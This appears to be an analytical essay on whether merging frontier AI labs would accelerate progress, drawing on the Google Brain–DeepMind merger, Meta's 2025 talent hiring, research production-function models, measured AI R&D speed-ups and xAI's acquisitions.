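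Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that AI is probably speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Better internal models are part of the reason, and Anthropic also seems somewhat better at using them. A merger could give DeepMind's researchers the group's best model almost immediately. If that model were Anthropic's, it could probably run on Google's chips, which Anthropic already uses.

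Giving all the merged project's researchers the best internal model would share knowledge much faster than teaching them another lab's methods. But the lab that owns that model already uses it, so the frontier would speed up only because more people and chips were working with it. The gain would last only until the other labs would have built something similar themselves. That might take two months if the labs' internal models are as close as their released ones, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they are.

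Labs may keep their secrets for longer in future. Competition had been pushing companies to release models soon after training them, so Buck thought in May that insiders' advantage was shrinking. But he warned that a lab could become more secretive if its AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. Mills describes a different reason for holding models back that would have the same effect on rivals.

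### When two labs make the same discovery

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it takes to determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. The conjecture was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI found an algorithm whose time grows slightly more slowly than that. Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards, and two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

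Anthropic reported that its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, before OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. So Anthropic did not need OpenAI's announcement to find the answer. But both labs could build on the same published mathematics, including hundreds of papers that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

With hindsight, one of the two efforts was redundant. The refutation would have appeared on the same day if Anthropic had worked on something else, and Anthropic would presumably have published it not much later if OpenAI had. A single project could have spared one lab the work, but it would have brought the result forward by at most about ten days, even if it had published as soon as the first model succeeded.

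The labs couldn't have known in advance that both would succeed. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given for the earlier release. If two labs each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% if their chances are independent, but only 10% if they can solve exactly the same problems.

A single shared success can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The earlier release solved 372 major problems, which at a success rate below 10% implies at least 3,720 attempts. A second lab that tried the same list with an independent 10% chance on each problem would solve about 37 of those 372 by luck. The timing is better evidence. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years before two models disproved it in the same month, so both labs' models had probably reached the necessary ability at about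 the same time.

The refutations are therefore evidence of both waste and reliability, but the waste was probably small, since this was one problem among thousands. The second effort used few resources and provided a backup in case the first one failed. It also gave mathematicians a second paper to study, though OpenAI's proof already came with a computer-checked version.

A second lab can be more useful when it finds a different solution. After OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, Anthropic employees said that their Mythos model could do it too, with a "cute, simple proof". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* says that Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. Anthropic's staff already knew that the problem had a solution, so this was not a fully independent discovery. But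 the different routes suggest that models from different labs have somewhat different strengths. A merged project that trained only one flagship model could run it thousands of times on a problem, but every run would tend to share that model's weaknesses.

Duplicated work may waste more resources in AI research than in mathematics, because labs announce new theorems but usually keep new training methods secret. If two labs get the same idea for an improvement from their models in the same month, both may test it because neither knows about the other's work. This could become more common as AI does more of the research, particularly if the labs' models keep reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time.

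## Google Brain and DeepMind: two leading labs merged in 2023

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Both were among the best in the world and were building similar language models, so their merger is the closest real test of combining frontier labs. It was also about as easy as such a merger can be, because Google already owned both labs and supplied their chips.

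### Two labs with one owner

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run it. Brain was part of Google Research in California, under Jeff Dean. The Next Web wrote in 2023 that the two labs had developed an internal rivalry. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside Google typically thought DeepMind worked on ideas that might have no direct use in products. A podcast transcript on Podchaser contrasts DeepMind's work on games and protein folding with Brain's work on chatbots and photo editing, and describes a "culture clash" that Hassabis had to manage.

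By 2022 the labs were doing much of the same work. Jeff Dean said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that Brain had its own language models, other teams at Brain and Google Research were working on models that also handled images, and DeepMind had Chinchilla and Flamingo. He wrote a one-page memo calling it stupid to split Google's compute, best people and best ideas this way. He proposed a single model instead, which he later named Gemini, after the twins.

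Brain also divided its chips among its researchers by quota. Dean's interviewer told him that someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Google thought OpenAI had an advantage because it was willing to bet everything on one project. Dean said he would "somewhat agree".

Keeping the labs separate could waste compute. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. A week later Brain published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and only 1.4 tokens for each. PaLM used more than four times as much compute as Chinchilla but scored only about two percentage points higher on a common test of general knowledge. Brain could have used that compute much better if it had known DeepMind's results before it started, though the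 labs could have shared those results in an earlier conversation without merging.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave speed as the main reason for merging. He predicted in the 2023 announcement, Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis became head of the merged lab, and Dean became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams.

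### From the first Gemini to Gemini 4

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google announces the merger |
| December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models |
| April 2024 | Google Research's remaining model-building teams join the lab |
| October 2024 and January 2025 | The teams behind the Gemini app and its developer tools join |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 overtakes rival models |
| Summer 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses three release dates |
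| August 2026 | Hassabis hands over daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| September 2026 | Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 2026 | Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon |

The first Gemini came out about eight months after the merger was announced, whereas ICL took more than six years to deliver its first new computer. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that work on it had begun in early 2023. The largest version reached the public in February 2024 and roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier.

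In April 2024, Pichai told staff in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that he was moving Google's remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". He also credited the 2023 merger with helping to speed up Gemini.

Gemini 3 put Google ahead in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it again. Pichai promised the next major model for June 2026, but it never came out (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Google had delayed the model because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times (*Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab (DeepTech, *Gemini为什么突然又行了*, 2026).

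Google recovered quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three labs on 30 September, with its first model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' updated index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). Only selected users had access to either model at first. Google announced general access to Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and to Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

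Test results may overstate how good these models are. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Argon disappointing when they used it, though Google called the report inaccurate. Carbon also trailed several rivals at professional tasks such as preparing briefings. But Google was clearly back at or near the frontier by late October.

### What the merger may have contributed

Google took the lead in November 2025, fell behind in the summer of 2026 and recovered that autumn. It had a single lab throughout, so the merger can't explain those swings, though it may have raised Google's average position.

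Any of several other changes around the time of the merger could have improved Google's models even if the labs had stayed separate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reportedly led Google's managers to declare a "code red". Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending from about $32 billion in 2023 to more than $90 billion in 2025. Google's founders also came back, and Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Sergey Brin had been "in the weeds, programming".

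Pooling the labs' chips probably helped to a limited extent. If Brain and DeepMind had equal shares of the chips, using all of them for one model would have doubled the compute available to it. That equals about six months of growth in compute at the recent rate of fourfold a year.

A merger may have been the only practical way for Google to get this gain. It could have given all the chips to one lab instead, but the other lab's researchers would then have had little to work with, and many would presumably have left.

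Gemini's leaders are sure the merger was worth it. Noam Shazeer said in the Transcript Desk conversation that one unified team was much better than five small ones. Jeff Dean admitted that having large teams eight time zones apart was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", but thought they had managed it well. They know more about the merger than anyone outside Google, but they were praising their own project in a video that Google made to promote a new model.

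We can't compare the merged lab with a Google that had the same alarm, money and chips but kept two labs. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't adequate substitutes for that comparison. They were often ahead of Google without merging with anyone, but they had also concentrated on language models earlier and differ from Google in many other ways.

It is even less clear that the merger sped up progress at the frontier. Gemini 3 did so only briefly, since rivals passed it with their next updates. Part of its effect may have come through competition, because its success led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. A merger that also included OpenAI would have lost that effect.

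### The late bet on coding

Nolan interviewed three current Google DeepMind employees and a former one for the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Three engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritise coding.

One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025. Google was then protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, while rivals were working on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. Those skills turned out to matter well beyond programming. Anthropic, for example, used the technology behind its programming tool to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write code. The engineer said that by the time a lab notices such a mistake, months have passed and "then it also becomes political".

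Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were focused on that. That work had started before the August shake-up. When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May, Vinyals described coding as its main focus. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Google's score rose from 4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 57% with Argon. Carbon then came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a broader index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

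So Google took about 15 months to get from the original mistake to second place. Users of coding agents lost little, because Anthropic and OpenAI had different priorities. If the three labs had been one project with Google's priorities, good coding agents would probably have arrived later. That would have slowed AI research too, since the labs now use these agents to write much of their own code.

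The rivals also helped Google see its mistake, because it could compare its models with theirs. A merged project would have to notice a neglected approach itself or learn of it from a foreign competitor. It might keep a small team on the approach, as Los Alamos did with implosion, but the engineers' account suggests priorities set at the top reached most of the lab.

The merger of Brain and DeepMind itself is harder to blame for this. In 2022, while still a separate lab, DeepMind built AlphaCode, a system that entered programming contests, and it might have kept working on coding without the merger. But both labs would still have answered to Pichai, who was worried about search. A government project would have no search business to protect, though it would have other distractions, such as whatever the military wanted first.

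A single owner can also change direction quickly once it decides to. A second engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to failure with a huge reorganisation that shifts compute and priorities. The August reorganisation can't fully account for Gemini 4, because Google said it had begun training the model before then. According to DeepTech, Kavukcuoglu attributes the recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If he is right, a lab's position may come to depend more on how well it uses its own models and less on how it organises its staff.

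### Who left, and why

In May 2026, four of Gemini's leaders recounted the merger together. By August, only Kavukcuoglu of the four was still at Google. Shazeer had joined OpenAI, and Dean and Vinyals had left in the week of the reorganisation. Several researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, had moved to Anthropic.

Employees told Nolan that people left because rivals were offering a lot of money, because they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, and because being behind was frustrating. One engineer, who had long worked 60-hour weeks, said that people burn out. Google had paid some staff large bonuses to stay. Its spokesperson replied that people regularly move between technology companies and that Google was focused on attracting those who shared DeepMind's mission.

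Some of the unhappiness did concern the merger. Staff in London felt that power was moving to California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that DeepMind was losing its identity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that oversight of Gemini had moved there with him over the past year. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Yet the day after the reorganisation, more than three years after the merger, staff learned that some teams were moving out of DeepMind into the rest of Google.

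The departures haven't visibly hurt Gemini so far. Siegler argued in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep* that they might help it, and Carbon took first place less than three months later. But the people who left had worked on Gemini until the summer, so any damage may show only in later models.

Defence work caused a separate dispute. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and said the deal had triggered his decision. Staff in London had begun a campaign to unionise in May. Their complaint dated from February 2025, when Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international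 norms. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service and said it would negotiate in good faith.

Nolan names only Turner as resigning over the Pentagon deal, and writes that many employees barely noticed it. The signatories were about 0.3% of Google's staff. On this evidence, a government project would not lose most of its researchers just because it did defence work.

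A national project could still lose more researchers than Google did. Most of Google's researchers can avoid military work, but they might not be able to in a national project. Anthropic has refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the researchers who object most to such uses may already work there, and a merger would bring them in. Many of DeepMind's staff also live in London, and some might not qualify for American security clearance or want to move.

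Pay would also be a problem in a merged project. Researchers would want compensation for the shares they already held, and the rich ones could stop working. To keep them, the government would probably have to match what the companies pay, even though no American rival would be left to lure them away with shares.

### Unifying the software

Brain and DeepMind had more compatible software than most rivals would. Both trained their largest models on Google's TPU chips using JAX, a programming framework that Brain had developed. They used different libraries on top of it, such as Haiku at DeepMind and T5X at Brain, and had different working habits. Google still had to combine the teams that ran its machine-learning systems, and had done so by April 2024. Pichai hoped this would bring faster decisions and "smarter compute allocation".

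OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no such common base, since each has its own training software and mix of chips. A few years ago, rewriting one lab's system to work with another's could have taken a large team years.

AI agents now do much of this kind of work. Jeff Dean told Latent Space that coding tools had become vastly better within a year or two, and that engineers could hand them fairly complex jobs. Franzen reports that Google has described agents helping to move C and C++ code to Rust, a safer language, with testing and human review of sensitive changes. Google also says that Carbon has worked for days at a time, finding and fixing bugs in large codebases. Google sells these tools, and none of this shows what it would cost to move a whole training system.

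Training software is harder to move because it is harder to check. An ordinary program should give the same output before and after the move, so an agent can run thousands of tests and fix whatever fails. But two kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently, so the same training run will gradually diverge on them even if the code is correct. Engineers can train a small model on both systems and compare the results, but they must then judge whether a small difference is harmless or caused by a bug. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips run together for weeks, and testing for them takes up chips that the lab could otherwise use for research.

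Code moved to a different chip may also run less efficiently, because labs tune it to a particular chip's memory and connections. Google goes further and designs its chips and models to suit each other. Jeff Dean said in the Latent Space interview that the fast links between TPUs suit models that read very long texts, and models that divide their parameters into many specialised parts. Those models might run on Nvidia's chips but use them less efficiently. If moving to common software wasted 10% of the five American labs' 6.13 million H100-equivalents, the loss would be about as large as SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

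Agents can help here too, because speed is easy to measure. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Agents have improved a lot since then. Moving a frontier lab's training system to unfamiliar chips may now take months rather than years, and testing at full scale would probably take longer than writing the code.

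A merged project could put off much of this work by starting with one lab's software, but it would have to decide whose. Google could settle such a dispute because both labs already worked for Pichai, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would first have to agree on who was in charge.

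## Meta's hiring of rival researchers: what concentrated talent adds

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and gave them a lot of compute. Meta did not take over those companies' chips, products or customers. The case therefore shows the effect of concentrated talent alone more clearly than a merger would, although Meta was also buying chips very quickly.

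### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. Meta was already one of the largest buyers of AI chips, so its main problem was probably how it used them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, paid over $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

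A second group, focused on products, worked alongside the new unit, and many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets, according to Fortune (2026).

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4. The table gives scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Release | Score | Comparison at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 52 | Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 |
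| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | 62 | Behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53 |

The October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis seems to have rescaled its index more than once in this period, so only scores from the same month are comparable. In November, for example, its article *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put the standard version of Muse Wonder at 44.

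Muse Spark still had clear weaknesses. The Decoder reports that although Artificial Analysis thought the model had closed the gap with the frontier in one release, it scored 1,427 on a test of office work, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. Meta admitted to gaps in coding and long tasks. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Muse Wonder did better and that another tester, Vals, ranked it first on cybersecurity.

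Meta took about a year to get close to the frontier and 18 months to get very close. Such fast progress suggests that a company with plenty of chips can fix weak research by hiring. But Google recovered from a bad summer in 2026 while losing prominent researchers, so hiring rivals' staff isn't the only way to catch up.

### The tenfold gain in efficiency

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it can now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The comparison covers pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Meta trained a series of small models with its new methods, fitted a curve to the results, and used the curve to estimate the compute needed for a given level of performance.

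A tenfold gain sounds like a major discovery, but catching up could account for most of it. In the MIT study of company secrets, OpenAI got about twice as much out of its compute as Meta did. The RAND study puts industry-wide progress in algorithms at about threefold a year. If Meta had caught up with OpenAI's methods and also made a normal year of progress, its efficiency would have risen by a factor of

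2 × 3 = 6

This leaves a factor of about 1.7 to explain, and the uncertainty in the MIT estimates is larger than that. The recruits may have achieved most of the gain by bringing methods their old labs already used.

Meta also says its new methods are much more efficient than those behind the leading base models "available for comparison". A base model is the model a lab has at the end of pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs, so the comparison is probably with the best open models. Outside testers can measure how well Muse models perform, but not how much compute Meta used to train them.

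More compute also helped. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. Meta attributes the model's better results on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

### What it cost, and who stayed

Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on compute in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to Forlini. This helps explain why it would pay so much for people. If better researchers made $145 billion of chips and data centres 10% more productive, the gain would be worth $14.5 billion a year, about as much as the Scale AI deal. The true gain would be smaller because Meta uses many of its chips for advertising and serving users, but even a fraction of $14.5 billion would pay for a lot of researchers.

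Several of the researchers Meta recruited soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios, which also notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. Top researchers told Axios that they care about compute, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A merged project could offer more compute than anyone else, but it would have only one set of leadership jobs, compared with five across five separate labs.

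A team drawn from several rival labs rebuilt Meta's pretraining software and methods in nine months and used them to train a competitive model. That speed is encouraging for a merger. But the recruits had chosen to join Meta, and probably few people there wanted to keep the methods behind Llama 4. In a merger of leading labs, each lab would have good reason to defend its own methods.

### Catching up is not the same as speeding up the frontier

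None of the three models in the table had the top score when it came out. Meta's models got much better, but the best AI available to anyone may have been no better than if the researchers had stayed where they were.

The labs that lost staff kept advancing. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, a few months after Meta's hiring campaign. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. These labs might have advanced even faster if they had kept the people they lost.

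Moving a researcher from OpenAI to Meta can speed up frontier research if the person gets more done at Meta, for example because Meta has more chips to spare, even though the field gains no researcher. It can also put pressure on rivals. Forlini writes that Meta's popular Muse assistant compelled OpenAI to unveil a competing product. A merger would also concentrate talent, but it would remove a competitor, whereas Meta's hiring strengthened one.

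### What extra researchers are worth

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

*A* is the quality of a lab's algorithms, *K* is its experiment compute and *L* is its number of researchers. *F* combines compute and researchers into a single amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

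λ sets the parallelisation penalty, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". With λ = 1 there is no penalty, and with λ = 0.5 doubling the effort raises the rate of improvement by only 41%.

Whitfill and Wu allow for a penalty but don't estimate it. Erdil and colleagues, whose 2024 work they discuss, found that the ratio λ/(1 − φ) could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. We can't work out the penalty from the ratio alone, because a ratio of 1 could mean that λ is 1 and φ is 0, or that both are 0.5. In the first case, doubling the research effort immediately doubles the rate of improvement, and in the second it raises that rate by 41%.

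The penalty matters less in the long run. Suppose research effort grows steadily, φ is below 1, and a merger doubles the effort once. In this model, the merged lab is eventually ahead of its old path by as long as the effort would have taken to double without the merger. If that would have taken a year, the lab ends up a year ahead, and the lead stops growing. A larger penalty only makes the lead take longer to build up. So pooling research effort, like pooling chips, gives a one-off gain unless something makes the lead compound.

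### Can researchers replace compute?

Meta added researchers much faster than most labs can, and it could do so only because it had chips for them to use. At a lab with few chips, extra staff might spend their time waiting for experiments to run, but they could also think harder about which experiments to run, or get more out of small ones.

Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which effect is stronger from labs' past spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose a lot relative to the price of compute. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, labs should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. With a σ of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices leads labs to use about 2% more compute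 per researcher.

Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the simpler version, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. As those models grow, each experiment uses more compute, so a lab with ten times as many chips may still run only as many useful experiments as before. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

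The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, a serious problem for a model of that number's effect. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that final runs take a much smaller share of research compute than this ratio implies, though the two ratios may be based on different definitions of training. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages are guesses.

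The table shows how the rate of improvement changes if a lab doubles its researchers but keeps the same chips. It assumes that researchers and compute have equal weight. A value of 1 means no gain.

| How easily researchers replace compute | No penalty (λ = 1) | Large penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 1.47 | 1.21 |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

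For the most optimistic setting, the calculation is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2^0.61)^(1/0.61) ≈ 1.47

where 0.61 is (σ − 1)/σ. So doubling the staff speeds up research by nearly half in the optimistic setting and not at all in the pessimistic one.

Unlike hiring, a merger pools chips as well as staff. If two equal labs merge, the new lab has twice as much of both, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The speedup then depends only on the penalty, and the merged lab improves its algorithms 1.41 to 2 times as fast as either old lab did, ignoring any slowdown from integrating the two labs. If researchers can't replace compute, hiring alone should add little, but a merger should still produce a faster lab.

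The model also treats all researchers as equally good, but Meta was paying for exceptional ones. A researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of every chip those experiments use. This is the best argument for concentrating talent, since it means the best people should direct as much compute as they can manage.

### When AI does much of the research

AI models now do a growing share of this work, and the supply of them depends on compute. Whitfill and Wu's formula for a future in which AI can fully replace researchers is

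L = H + A × C / c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the compute available for running AI, and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms, *A*, let the same chips run more of them.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI does the work of another 9,000. Doubling the human staff now raises total research labour by only 10%. With σ = 1, equal weights and no penalty, the rate of improvement rises by about 5%, compared with 41% when humans did everything. Doubling the lab's chips gives it twice the experiments and another 9,000 AI researchers, so the rate rises by

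√(2 × 1.9) − 1 ≈ 95%

If AI can do the same work as people, nearly all the research benefit of a merger comes from the chips. The lead can also compound, because better algorithms provide more research labour, which can be used to find still better ones. The limits on pooling research effort described above might then no longer hold.

METR has the best evidence of how much AI already contributes to AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the measured speed-up to 1.4 times. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic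 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

On METR's central figures, AI alone makes Anthropic 1.8 times as fast. To get the same speedup by hiring, with its chips fixed, Anthropic would have needed about 3.2 times as many researchers (1.8²) in the σ = 1 setting without a penalty, or 10 times as many with λ = 0.5. At the low end of METR's range, it would have needed only 1.5 to 2.4 times as many. These figures assume that model capabilities improve in line with research output. If they do, AI may already be worth as much to Anthropic as the combined staff of several rival labs.

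The estimate is also evidence against the most pessimistic setting in the table. If extra research labour were useless without extra experiments, AI could hardly have sped up Anthropic so much, unless mainly by choosing better experiments. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has so far observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

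### Can AI choose the experiments?

If AI wrote the code but people still had to decide what to test, the best researchers might be more valuable than ever. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, which measures how well a person or an AI model designs experiments and learns from the results. They gave eight research problems to 24 human experts and 20 AI models. Each participant chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all on a single H100, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.

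They then compared how much chip time each model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus and $9,123 with a human expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

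An efficiency gain like this is better than the same increase in pooled chips. Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another, so doubling efficiency halves the time needed to reach a result. A merged project with twice as many chips could run more experiments at once, but it would still need to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

A lab with many chips can also make up for having fewer talented people by using the chips to make better choices. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% at a 53% higher cost, although the margin of error includes no improvement.

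The results don't show that AI has replaced good researchers. The models didn't have to choose the problems, which were easy to check and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has kept doubling only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

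Jaffe and Sherburn found no AI submission that contained a wholly new idea. That sounds damning, but the human experts didn't produce one either.

METR's other tests show a similar divide between work that is easy to check and work that needs judgement. In one pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

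As long as people are better than AI at some essential part of research, that part will limit how fast a lab can go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, along with compute for experiments, training and running AI. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project almost instantly, and people still do the other 10% at their old speed. The project then takes about a tenth of the time, nearly all of it human work. Someone who does that work twice as fast, or makes better decisions, has far more effect than before.

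This makes pooling thousands of ordinary researchers through a merger much less useful than it was a few years ago. It may still be worth bringing together the few people who are unusually good at choosing research problems, at least until AI gets better at that too. But Meta's experience suggests that a lab can hire many of them without merging with its rivals.

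## X, xAI and SpaceX: merging a lab with a source of user data

The researchers Meta hired could bring their knowledge but not their old employers' user data. To get another company's private data, a lab usually has to license it or buy the company. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of three such deals since March 2025, two of which involved a large source of private data.

xAI first bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, and Musk wrote that it would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies, as Fortune (2025) reports. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. Then in June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, which makes a popular tool for writing code with AI, for $60 billion in shares.

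The SpaceX deal had little to do with user data. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that Musk wanted to build data centres in space. The deal also gave xAI a richer parent, as Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) emphasises. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, shows that the AI business, including X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while the satellite internet business made $4.4 billion.

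### What X's posts did for Grok

xAI had been training its Grok models on X posts since 2023, when Musk already controlled both companies. The merger therefore gave it little data that it didn't already have. It did secure xAI's access, and in June 2025 X changed its rules to stop outside developers from using its posts to train large models.

X users write about 350 million posts a day, according to Social Media Today. In 2023, original posts and replies made up 40% of the total, and the rest were quotes and reposts. If that share still holds and a typical post is about 40 tokens long, X produces

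350 million × 0.4 × 40 × 365 ≈ 2 trillion tokens a year

That is a lot of text, but much of it is repetitive, and some people think bots and political influence campaigns dominate the site.

Grok also searches X for recent posts when it answers questions, which keeps its answers up to date without further training. SpaceX emphasizes this feature in its prospectus. It also warns there that Grok's development could suffer if people post less or worse material on X, though companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents.

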